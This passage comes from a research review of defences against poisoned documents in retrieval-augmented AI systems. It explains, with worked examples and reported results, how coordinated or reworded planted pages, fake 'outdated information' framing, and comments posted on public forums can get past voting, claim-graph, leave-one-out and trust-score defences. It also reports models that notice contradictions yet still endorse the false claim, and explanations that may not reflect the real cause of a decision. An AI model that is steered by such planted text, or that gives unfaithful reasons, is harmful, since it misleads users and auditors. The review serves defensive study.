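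Contradictions accounted for less than 2% of the verifier's flags, while 87% of the planted text it caught had failed the written criteria. Saxena and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly try to change how the model works rather than what it treats as fact. This is hard to accept, because the text they inserted was designed to be false. It seems more likely that the verifier often rejected the right passages for reasons other than their being false. Someone auditing those decisions would see that a passage had failed a criterion but might never learn that its claim was wrong.

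In another study, with 100 examples, four annotators saw a question, a passage, the criteria and the verifier's flags, and decided whether applying the criteria would correctly identify the passage as a problem. Their decisions were correct 86% of the time, and they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 5. People can evidently use the criteria, though seeing the verifier's flags may have helped them. The study did not test whether the criteria caused the verifier's decisions.

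In *InstructRAG*, by Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), the model writes out its reasons when it answers. To create examples, a model receives a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and explains which documents are useful and how they lead to that answer. These explanations then go into the prompt or serve as training data. For a new question, the model writes a similar explanation that includes its answer. In Case A, it might write that three pages support 1932 and that the fourth conflicts with them.

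Llama-3-8B reached 65.7% accuracy on Natural Questions when trained on explanations, compared with 56.6% when trained on answers alone. Across five question sets, the method had an average relative improvement of 8.3% over the best alternative. The misleading documents in these tests came from ordinary search errors, so the results show better handling of noise but not how well the method would work under attack.

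In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) train models to write a more structured record, which they call a think trace. For each document, the model first records a verdict (supports, partially supports or irrelevant), a key fact and a rating of the source. It then classifies the conflict as none, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, it answers with citations or refuses.

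This classification distinguishes Case A, where the right label would be "misinformation", from Case C, where it would be "outdated information". The two labels call for opposite answers. But an attacker who presents a planted page as an update is trying to get the case labeled "outdated information".

Mishra and colleagues measured how well models recognised questions that the documents couldn't answer. Across four models and three prompts, the F1 score for refusing was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 after it. When two of the models were trained on the same examples without the trace, they did worse on every measure with the short prompt. Only 37 of the 736 test questions involved misinformation, so the results are mainly evidence about honest disagreement and missing information.

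### Maps of support and contradiction

A written explanation can leave out a comparison that affected the result. A claim graph records each comparison as a link between two claims, and the system uses those links to decide which claims to keep.

In *ArbGraph*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a language model splits each document into single facts. "The bridge opened in 1932 and has six lanes" becomes two claims. The system merges claims that mean the same thing, keeps a list of their sources, and links related claims that support or contradict each other. Each claim has a credibility p between 0 and 1. In every round, the system looks for contradictory pairs in which both claims are still credible and ranks them by

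I = (p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|)

The system ranks pairs of conflicting claims, putting close contests between strong claims first. A language model reads the top three pairs, along with the claims that support each side. If it finds enough evidence to choose a winner, the system adds 0.8 to the winner's log-odds and subtracts 0.8 from the loser's. A claim that starts with a credibility of 0.5 falls to 0.31 after one loss and 0.17 after two. The final answer uses only claims with a credibility of at least 0.3, so the second loss would exclude this claim.

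In Case B, the three planted statements giving the date as 1937 merge into one claim, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the date. But the two honest statements giving 1932 also merge, because the system compares meanings and doesn't check whether two pages reached the same date independently. The decision then depends on the supporting claims, which the attacker can also write. One planted page might describe a ceremony in May 1937, and another the first tolls collected that summer.

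Using the small model Qwen3-4B, ArbGraph covered 83.3% of the expected facts on LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers. Ordinary RAG covered 63.5% and the best competing method 79.2%. The documents came from Wikipedia searches and contained no planted text.

MIRAGE, the system that Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *MIRAGE*, treats each sentence as a claim and uses a natural language inference model to compare sentences from different documents. It gives each claim a score of log(1 + n), where n is the number of claims that support it, plus smaller terms for the quality of the website and its search score. It then looks for the set of claims S with the highest total:

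F(S) = sum of the claims' scores + total support within S − total contradiction within S

The method starts with all the claims and removes one at a time as long as this raises the total. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims and penalises any that this evidence contradicts.

Suppose that in Case B each page makes one claim, every link has a weight of 1, and the smaller terms are zero. Each planted claim has two supporters and scores 1.10, while each honest claim has one supporter and scores 0.69. With all five claims, F is 2.7, because the six contradictions outweigh the four supporting links. Removing one honest claim raises F to 4.0, and removing both raises it to 6.3. Removing a planted claim first would have lowered it to 1.6. The system therefore keeps the three planted claims unless its search for opposing evidence finds enough pages that give 1932.

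A gate then lets the model use the retrieved evidence only if few of the remaining links are contradictions and the claims come from enough different websites. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge. In Case B, the three planted claims agree perfectly, so they pass both tests if the attacker has spread them over enough sites. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy.

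Their tests used a different kind of false text, which GPT-4o-mini produced by editing each genuine passage separately to introduce an error. The false passages therefore probably disagreed with one another as well as with the genuine ones. The table gives average factual accuracy scores, out of 100, for long answers by GPT-4o-mini. Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Questions that passed the gate |
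|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

The last row shows how much MIRAGE depends on the model's own knowledge. The gate blocked every list of false passages, so the score of 78.0 came from the model's memory. The small gain over 75.9 presumably came from prompting the model to be more cautious. The middle row is better evidence that the graph helps, because its score is well above what the model achieved from memory.

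Eletter and colleagues also checked 150 of the inference model's labels by hand. People agreed with 90.7% of them, but the model identified only 71% of the pairs where people judged that one claim did not support the other. An auditor could correct such errors in the graph one link at a time, which is harder with a single score for a whole document.

### Removing one document to see what changes

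If the system answers 1937 with all five pages and 1932 when one of them is missing, that page evidently changed the answer. Anyone can repeat the test. *RAGuard*, in the version by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues rather than the one by Cheng and colleagues, turns this into a filter. Its inference patch first answers from all k documents, then answers k more times, leaving out a different document each time. Each document gets the score

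A = (1 − s) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH is the amount by which removing the document lowers the model's uncertainty. In the main experiments, the system discards the document with the highest score and answers again.

Suppose the planted page in Case A has misled the reader into answering 1937. Removing that page changes the answer to 1932, while removing any other page probably leaves it at 1937, so the planted page gets the highest score. Even here the signal may be weak, because "The bridge opened in 1937" and "The bridge opened in 1932" differ by one digit and their embeddings may be almost the same. The paper acknowledges this problem for dates that are close together.

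The method fails in Case B. Leaving out any one planted page doesn't change the answer, because the other two still give 1937. Leaving out either honest page doesn't change it either. Every page therefore gets a score near zero, although the planted pages together determine the answer. To be sure of testing the group of three, the system would have to leave out every possible set of up to three pages in turn. That takes 25 extra answers for a list of five pages and 175 for a list of ten.

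Kumar and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less computation: remove the highest-scoring document, then repeat the test on the rest. But in Case B, the first round gives the system no good reason to choose a planted page. Even if it picked one, each of the two remaining planted pages would still keep the test from detecting the other in the second round. Kumar and colleagues have released code for this version but have not measured how well it works.

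With an ordinary dense retriever and 10% of the Natural Questions documents poisoned, the patch reduced attack success from 10.1% to zero. In the main tests, each list of five documents had at most one poisoned document, and the attack could affect only 33 to 190 questions per condition. With five documents, the method also needs six answers instead of one.

Like the attention filter, the patch can misclassify a legitimate page's influence as an attack. In Case C, it could remove the only correction and accurately give as its reason that the page changed the answer.

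### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the top five documents for the question again, and a language model judges whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The model briefly explains each judgement. The system replaces flagged documents with others it retrieves until five pass.

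In Case B, a user who knows the bridge's history reports that 1937 is wrong. RAGForensics then flags the three planted pages and leaves the two honest ones, even though the honest pages are in the minority. It can do this because the user supplied a fact that the other methods don't have.

RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly in tests of three attacks on three datasets. Each combination of attack and dataset used 50 wrong answers that the attack had caused, so every report was accurate. Some reports from real users would be wrong. If someone in Case A mistakenly or dishonestly reported 1932 as the error, the system would flag the three unpoisoned pages because they support that answer.

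To check whether an error came from the language model rather than an attack, Zhang and colleagues remove the flagged texts and ask again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that the texts didn't cause it. That check would not catch the false report in Case A. Removing the honest pages could well change the answer to 1937, which would seem to confirm an attack. The service therefore needs some evidence that a report is right before it deletes anything. The method is also limited to attacks that promote a particular answer.

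Chen and colleagues trace influence before the user sees an answer. Their detector, TRACE, measures how sensitive the reader is to each token in a document:

influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y)‖

Here x is the token's embedding and y is a fixed phrase that an answer might begin with. The formula measures how much a small change in the token could alter the probability of that phrase. The detector takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and looks for phrases that recur across documents. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of y and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

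When TRACE raises an alarm, a person can check the recurring words, which are often the attacker's answer. TRACE identified at least part of that answer for about 90% of attacked questions from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and for more than 70% from HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, it detected 99.0% of attacks in 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 95.9% in 9.0 seconds using the same model.

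The bridge example shows why the clue needs interpretation. At the most sensitive setting, a phrase must recur in three documents to set off the alarm. The alarm could then name 1937 in Case B, but it could also name 1932, the honest answer, in Case A. At the setting Chen and colleagues call balanced, the threshold is four documents, and neither case would set off the alarm.

### The model's memory as an extra source

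Most of these methods compare documents that the attacker may have written. A language model also has knowledge from its training, which someone who plants a page today can't change. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats that knowledge as one more source.

1. The model writes a passage about the question from memory, or states that it has no reliable information.
2. It reads this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled by origin. It groups those that agree, notes where the groups conflict and leaves out irrelevant material.
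3. It proposes an answer from each group, compares how reliable the groups are and chooses one answer.

In Case B, a model that can recall 1932 adds a vote for that answer, turning a three-to-two vote into a tie. It can then choose 1932 if it rates that group as more reliable. If the bridge is too obscure for the model to recall, the first step adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory with retrieved text on 1,000 questions, using ten Google results for each. The two conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. Memory was correct in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in the other 52.6%, so a rule that always favoured one of them would be wrong in about half of the conflicts. These were ordinary search results, and memory would presumably be correct more often in conflicts with results that an attacker had poisoned.

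They report that Astute RAG at least matched the model's performance without retrieval when every retrieved passage was unhelpful. False passages were harder to ignore in tests by Eletter and colleagues. When all the retrieved passages were false, Astute RAG with GPT-4o-mini scored 74.9 on LongFact, far above ordinary RAG's 49.1 but below the 86.9 that the model scored with no documents. The model had the right information in memory for many of these questions, but the false passages still changed some of its answers.

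### Recognising a suspicious text and still believing it

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instructed DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know" when documents conflicted. On questions from SciFact and Natural Questions, this reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. Yu and colleagues report that on those 24% of questions, the model noticed the contradictions in its written reasoning but still endorsed the false claim. They call this the monitoring-control gap.

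The exact size of the gap is uncertain. They also report that the model answered "I don't know" on 82% of the poisoned questions, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, so either some replies did both or the two counts used different rules. Even a smaller gap would matter for this view, because it would mean a correct reason can appear in the record without affecting the answer.

Yu and colleagues argue informally that a model can't inspect a passage without attending to it, and that this attention affects everything the model computes afterwards. Dekel and colleagues found that planted text changes how a model represents unpoisoned documents, which fits this argument. Cordon-MAS therefore keeps the original text away from the model that writes the answer, and divides the work among four components.

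1. An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, each with its source.
2. An auditor compares the claims and rejects the risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor calculates risk as

R = I · (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes when a claim is removed, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. In Case A, the planted claim has no support, so if its influence is 0.8, its risk is also 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. In Case B, two of the other four claims agree with each planted claim, so S is 0.5. Removing one planted claim hardly changes the answer, so I might be only 0.1. The risk is then 0.05, and all three planted claims pass.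 The influence measure has the same blind spot as RAGuard's inference patch.

Across five question sets, an average of 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Cordon-MAS, compared with 27.5% against ordinary RAG and 14.3% against RobustRAG. But the success rate varied a lot between samples of questions. On SciFact, it was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported one another, 70.3% of the attacks got past the auditor.

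The system also refused to answer 40% of ordinary questions. When it did answer, it was right more often than ordinary RAG, so it still answered about 49% of all questions correctly, close to ordinary RAG's 53%. A hospital might prefer those refusals to wrong answers, but they would frustrate people looking up everyday facts.

### Whether the stated reason caused the decision

A rationale is faithful if it describes what led to the decision. Suppose a model answers 1932 because that date was in its training data, then writes that it rejected the fourth page because the other three disagree with it. The pages do disagree, but the disagreement did not affect the answer. An administrator who relied on this rationale would expect the model to follow the majority next time, and might be wrong.

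The risk of recording a false reason is smallest when the record is the calculation that led to the removal. MIRAGE removes a claim because the links in its graph lower the total, and RAGuard's inference patch removes a document because the answers with and without it differ. A person can repeat either calculation. The links may be wrong, or the document's influence may be legitimate, but the record still shows the reason for the removal. A language model's explanation, however, may give a plausible reason for a choice the model made in some other way.

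Zhang and colleagues compared RAGForensics with a simple method in which they asked the answering model which texts it had used, and treated those it named after a wrong answer as poisoned. The method missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. The model may have been accurate in leaving out some of them, because a model that reads five texts with the same false answer might need only three. But an administrator who deleted only the texts the model named would leave some poisoned texts in place.

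Mishra and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They gave their trained models the correct verdicts on the documents, the correct type of conflict, or both. With correct verdicts, the documents supported the models' answers better in every configuration, so the verdicts in the trace probably do affect what the models write. The share of questions on which the models correctly chose to answer or refuse changed by at most 0.004 on average.

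One explanation is that the models decide whether to answer without relying much on the trace. Another is that they had little room to improve, since they already made the right choice on 93% to 98% of questions. A stricter test would put a wrong verdict into the trace while leaving the documents unchanged. If the models' decisions depend on the trace, those decisions should get worse.

An attacker can also supply the reason a model gives for its answer. CorruptRAG's planted text presents the correct answer as outdated, so a model that accepts it can explain its choice by saying that one document corrects the others. In Case C, the same explanation would be right. METEORA limits this risk by writing its criteria before it reads any documents, although its verifier still reads the planted text. With InstructRAG and the think trace, the model produces its reasons after it has read everything,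 including the attacker's account of the conflict.

Saxena and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust a system too much, and recommend regular checks that its reasons match its behaviour. For the bridge, this would mean removing the page cited in the system's explanation and asking the question again. It would also mean looking up the opening date in the harbour authority's own records, since an attacker could have written both the false date and the reason for believing it.

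## Whether poisoned documents are a minority of what is retrieved

Voting works if only a few of the retrieved documents are planted, while removing a group of similar documents works only if there are enough planted documents to form one. Which condition holds depends on how many documents the attacker plants, how the retriever ranks them, and how many unpoisoned documents address the question.

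### Three planted passages and five places

Li and colleagues, who built CoordGuard to remove close groups, counted how many planted passages reached the reader. They planted three for each Natural Questions query. In their retriever, BM25 picks 50 candidates from the corpus, then Contriever reorders them and keeps five. In the main test, Li and colleagues added the planted passages directly to the 50 candidates. In a second test, they put the passages in the corpus, so the passages first had to reach BM25's top 50.

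| | Added to the candidates | Indexed in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three in the top five, a majority | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| Attack success with no defence | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Attack success with voting | 51.2% | 41.7% |

The last two rows count only questions with at least one planted passage in the top five.

The right-hand column is closer to a real attack by someone who can only publish documents. There, the planted passages held a majority for 19.9% of questions. When at least one was retrieved, they were a minority about three-quarters of the time, which favours voting. But 19.9% is not a general rate. The attacker had only three passages to place, and PoisonedRAG's five texts filled 96% of the top five results when a dense retriever searched the whole corpus without a BM25 first stage.

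Poisoned passages can also win the vote when they are a minority of what is retrieved. In the main test, attacks succeeded against the two voting methods, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, 22.8% of the time when one planted passage reached the top five, 51.9% with two, which is still a minority, and 59.1% with three. Two matching false answers were often enough to win, probably because the other three passages often didn't give the answer or gave different ones. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the certificates for these methods, which depend on how many useful honest answers agree.

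Those three figures come from different sets of questions. Planted passages may fill more of the retrieved places when little honest evidence exists, and such questions would be easy to attack anyway. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in a test that kept the questions and honest passages fixed. With no defence, the reader gave the attacker's answer to 6.4% of questions when nothing was planted, 48.4% with one planted passage, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three, so the first passage did most of the damage. Compared with these rates, voting roughly halves the attacker's success when one passage is planted and has almost no effect against two or three.

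CoordGuard's calibrated mode did better than voting even in the corpus test, where planted passages seldom held a majority. Its attack success rate was 33.3%, compared with 41.7% for voting, and its clean accuracy was 29.1%, up from 21.6% for voting. On this collection, even pairs of planted passages caused problems for voting.

### TriShieldRAG

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence because they expected an attacker would find it hard to get past every layer.

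1. The ingest guard examines each document separately. It looks for repetitive wording and for signs that someone wrote the document for one question, such as a word-for-word copy of that question. It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. (The design also has a check for documents unlike the rest of the corpus, but that check was inactive in the tests.)
2. The retrieval scorer gives each remaining document a trust score and drops those below 0.35:

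trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

Provenance is a rating of the document's source. Consistency is the share of the document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's score, which gets the lowest weight because the attacker can raise it.

3. Three language models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) read the same remaining documents and vote. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and accepts whatever the second vote produces.

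Mohanty and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's published texts, planting five for each of 100 questions and retrieving five documents per question. On Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. The ingest guard accounted for nearly all of this reduction. Each planted document scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, and that score came entirely from the check for a copied question.

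They then left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title, but kept the false passages the same. All 500 documents now passed the guard, on this dataset and on the two others they checked.

| Dataset | Defence | With the copied question | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 79% | 56% |
| | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

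Without the copied question, the attack on the undefended system also became weaker on Natural Questions, probably because the planted documents ranked lower. But TriShieldRAG no longer helped on either dataset, and on Natural Questions it made things slightly worse. The defence failed even though the planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned, which lowered their trust scores by 0.18 relative to documents from unknown sources. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have no such label.

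### Tipping points well below one half

Mohanty and colleagues varied the share of poisoned documents and measured where the trust score's consistency term began to favour them over honest ones. This happened at 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO. They had expected 0.5, meaning that the score would favour honest documents as long as they were the majority. The two halves of the Natural Questions set gave 0.209 and 0.219, so a few unusual questions don't explain the low figure for that dataset.

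With five documents, a share of 0.214 is barely more than one document. Once there is a second planted document, the planted documents look more consistent than the honest ones. The consistency measure counts shared words, and texts written to support one claim have more words in common than honest passages do.

MS MARCO was the exception, apparently because its unpoisoned passages are short web extracts full of the same stock phrases. Mohanty and colleagues had proposed a formula that predicted each tipping point from how similar the documents of each kind were to one another. Before measuring MS MARCO, they used the formula to predict a tipping point below 0.214. They measured 0.558 and withdrew the formula. A defender would therefore have to measure the tipping point on the system's own corpus, using planted texts that resemble the attacker's.

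These thresholds apply to a score based on shared words. The 0.214 threshold is not a limit for RobustRAG, which votes over separate answers and fails when the false answers match or outnumber the useful ones from unpoisoned documents.

A faster search can also give a planted document more influence. Large systems use approximate search, which is faster than comparing a question with every document but misses some good matches. At the fastest setting that Mohanty and colleagues tried, it found only 72% of the passages that an exact search placed in the top five. They calculate that this raises the effective share of one planted document from 20% to about 26%. If a system always returns five documents, other passages would fill the gaps and the share would stay at 20%, but fewer of the four honest documents would contain the answer, so the effect on a vote could be much the same.

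### Three models reading the same documents

Mohanty and colleagues also bypassed the ingest guard and set the number of planted documents directly. In the table, agreement is the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer. The last column is the number of questions, out of 100, on which the system threw away an honest document before voting again.

| Planted among the five | Attack success | Agreement | Honest document discarded |
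|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The three models agreed most when every document was false. The models came from different companies and had different training data, but they all answered from the same five documents, so their votes lacked the independence that the jury theorem requires.

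Agreement was high whenever the documents were all of one kind and lower when they were mixed, so a user can't judge from it whether the answer is right. Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, which is too strong, because agreement was nearly as high when nothing was planted and the attacker's answer almost never appeared as it was when every document was planted.

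The second vote helped little. On some questions Claude gave the right answer, or noted that the documents contradicted one another, but the two smaller models outvoted it. A weighted vote sent these cases to a second round, but the system then discarded the genuine document because its trust score had fallen below those of the planted ones. When no documents were planted, the same process could start because the models phrased a correct answer differently.

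The table has no column for an undefended system given the same lists, so it doesn't show how much the two remaining layers helped at each poison share. Attack success rose steadily with the share, without a jump at one half. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG has the better design because it separates the documents, and adding more models does not. That conclusion supports voting when a list contains one planted document, but with four or five, separating the documents would only produce four or five false votes.

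### Six planted passages among ten

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined how reader models respond when planted passages make up a majority. Planting such a majority is a Sybil attack of the kind Douceur described, and "polymorphic" means that each passage is worded differently. They gave the reader model ten passages: six planted ones supporting the same false answer, two supporting the right answer and two others from the search results. Using Qwen2.5-72B and 500 questions, they compared six differently worded planted passages with six near-identical copies.

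| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer almost six times as often when the poisoned passages were worded differently from one another. It seems to have treated the reworded passages more like separate sources, as other models did with paraphrased evidence. Even so, when six in ten passages were poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer less than a quarter of the time.

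With the copies, only 16.4% of answers were correct, slightly fewer than with varied wording. Just 4.0% gave the attacker's answer, so the attack would look nearly harmless if measured by attack success rate alone.

Lee and Kim emphasise that when the retriever chose the passages, refusals and other wrong answers made up 47% to 66% of outputs under attack across five reader models. But in their results, the same two categories made up 52% to 71% of outputs with nothing planted, so the attack didn't cause most of them. The strict scoring could also reject a correct answer for its wording, and a more lenient rule raised accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

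The comparison with fixed lists measures the uncounted harm more clearly. For Llama-3.1-70B, correct answers fell from 46.4% on ordinary searches to 14.6% with six planted passages, a loss of about 32 points, while the attacker's answer rose by only 17 points. Attack success rate therefore missed nearly half of the loss. It can also hide differences between models because it doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers other than the attacker's, and a person checking a medicine dose would much rather see a refusal. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both gave the attacker's answer about 21% of the time, but Qwen declined to answer 36.0% of questions and GPT-OSS only 19.5%. GPT-OSS gave another wrong answer to 41.0%, partly because a length limit cut some of its replies short.

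Lee and Kim chose the six-in-ten split themselves, so their benchmark can't show how often attackers achieve it. For attackers who do, the benchmark supports the premise of cluster removal, because most of the reworded passages stayed close to one another in meaning. A filter for shared words caught all of the groups of copies and none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared embeddings, set at a similarity of 0.95, caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic.

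### One document that claims to replace the rest

Instead of planting many documents, an attacker can plant a single one written to override the others, as CorruptRAG does. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues describe another such attack, AuthChain, which builds a chain of supposed evidence and adds signs of authority. Their own attack, ToxicRAG, uses a story in which invented events have overturned the accepted answer. In the story, several institutions now endorse the false answer, so a reader that looks for agreement among sources finds it within that one document.

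Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with four small open models as readers. It matched or beat the best other attack in every combination of dataset and model, by up to 11 percentage points. But they didn't search the full collections, which contain millions of passages, and in the main tests they kept only the honest passages linked to the chosen questions.

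| Dataset | Honest passages searched | Honest passages per question | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115 to 127 | about 1.2 | 86% to 91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 2 | 74% to 80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | about 91 | 61% to 63% |

There is barely one honest passage per question, so most of a retrieved list must be about something else. The planted document is a minority of the list, but almost no honest passages compete with it. The attack did worse on datasets with more honest passages per question, which fits this explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The same language model wrote the planted texts and judged whether they had worked, and Lu and colleagues left testing the attack against defences for later work.

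CorruptRAG succeeded 83% of the time in Korn's test, where its poisoned document competed with correct ones. That makes the result better evidence that one document can override several. Mohanty and colleagues list CorruptRAG's originally reported success rates as 86% to 98%.

These results fit the claim behind voting defenses that planted documents are a minority, but they also show that this gives little protection to a system that puts every document in one prompt. Answering from each document separately should weaken such attacks. A text that calls the other sources outdated cannot discredit them if the model reads it alone, and it adds only one vote however many authorities it names. Cluster removal does little against these attacks.

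### User posts in research agents

Experiments with fixed datasets can't show how many planted pages a live search would return. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) came closer in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by studying agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink).

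Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses that the agents retrieved belonged to sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public can add text. The same pages kept appearing for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions. An attacker may therefore only need to add a comment to a page that already appears in the results.

The researchers intercepted the search results and added text promoting an invented product or business, without posting anything online. The table shows what happened when they added about 130 words to the end of up to three full discussion threads.

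| System | Added text as a share of retrieved words | Altered page retrieved | Invented name in the report, if retrieved | Invented name in the report, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.6% | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 0.5% | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 3.9% | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

These shares are measured in words, so they aren't comparable with a poison share, which is measured in documents. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words to the search extract of a single page. One page is about 8% of what Co-STORM retrieves for a question, 4% for STORM and 17% for OmniThink. When a system retrieved the altered page, its report named the invented entity 51% of the time for Co-STORM, 49% for STORM and 38% for OmniThink.

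So a very small minority can influence a report, but adding an item to a list is different from changing a bridge's opening date. An invented restaurant in a list of good restaurants contradicts none of the real ones, so ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph would have no edge between them. A keyword vote might remove the invented name because only one page mentions it, but it would also remove a real restaurant that only one page recommends.

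The results varied with the topic. Questions about weight-loss supplements retrieved almost no pages that the public could edit, so an attacker had almost nowhere to insert text. After moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said they were facing such attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions from similar forums through Co-STORM. The altered text appeared in the search results for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports named a supplement that doesn't exist.

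Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept searches by commercial agents, so they counted citations instead. Sites open to public posts supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so exposure probably differs a lot between products. Blocking such sites entirely in Co-STORM removed this route and lowered its average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score reflects the full loss, because it barely measures whether a report includes people's first-hand experience.

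### A concept that exists nowhere else

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made up a concept and posted about it on live sites that AI search tools often cite, using only the access that any new user of those sites has. Within seven days, eight of ten tools had cited the posts. The ten included ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and six Chinese services.

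Because the concept was new, the planted posts were the only relevant evidence, and neither a vote nor a comparison with other pages could have exposed them. PoisonedRAG's standard test involves the same situation, which can also occur outside experiments whenever someone invents a product, a scandal or a medical condition.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about established facts. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that all four tools aimed at the English-language web cited the concept, but that posts on other topics mostly did not appear. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim reliable control over arbitrary answers.

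Where the posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. On five pairs of topics with little competition, an article on a site that a tool already favoured had more effect than over 20 similar posts elsewhere. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site earned no citations within a week. This is reassuring about floods of new websites, and it supports ReliabilityRAG's assumption that web search is hard to manipulate from outside. But the favoured sites are often easy to join. Of 22 publishing platforms tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting, and 18 showed a review delay of minutes or none.

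Attackers can also pay someone else to post for them. Liu and colleagues bought a promotion service for $14, and the seller published 13 posts about a fabricated research topic. One AI search tool cited one of them within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't establish how often such services work, but it shows that an attacker can buy several coordinated posts cheaply.

### Google's spam policy

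Google now treats this kind of manipulation as spam, which its web search rules define to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google published this clarification on May 15, 2026, and that the clarification applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in those answers.

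Enforcing the policy could help keep planted pages a minority of the results, although the policy doesn't show how many reach them. Enforcement would probably work best against an attacker's own websites, which Google can rank lower or remove. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) connects the policy with the Cornell Tech study and argues that enforcement at the source is difficult. When the planted text is one comment in a long Reddit thread, Google can hardly penalise Reddit for it, and removing the thread would also remove the honest comments, so the forum's moderators have to do much of the work.

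## Whether the defences hold against an attacker who plans for them

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that predate the defences. PoisonedRAG's texts, for example, were not designed to get past a clustering filter or a limit on attention. An attacker who has read about a defence can write different documents, so a low success rate for the old ones may not hold for the new ones.

Many published defences for image classifiers failed against attackers who planned for them. The defences were meant to detect or resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. As Mohanty and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors by optimising images against whatever each one measured. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven worked mostly by hiding the gradients that guide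 an attacker's search, and tailored attacks broke them. Tramèr and colleagues also broke thirteen other defences.

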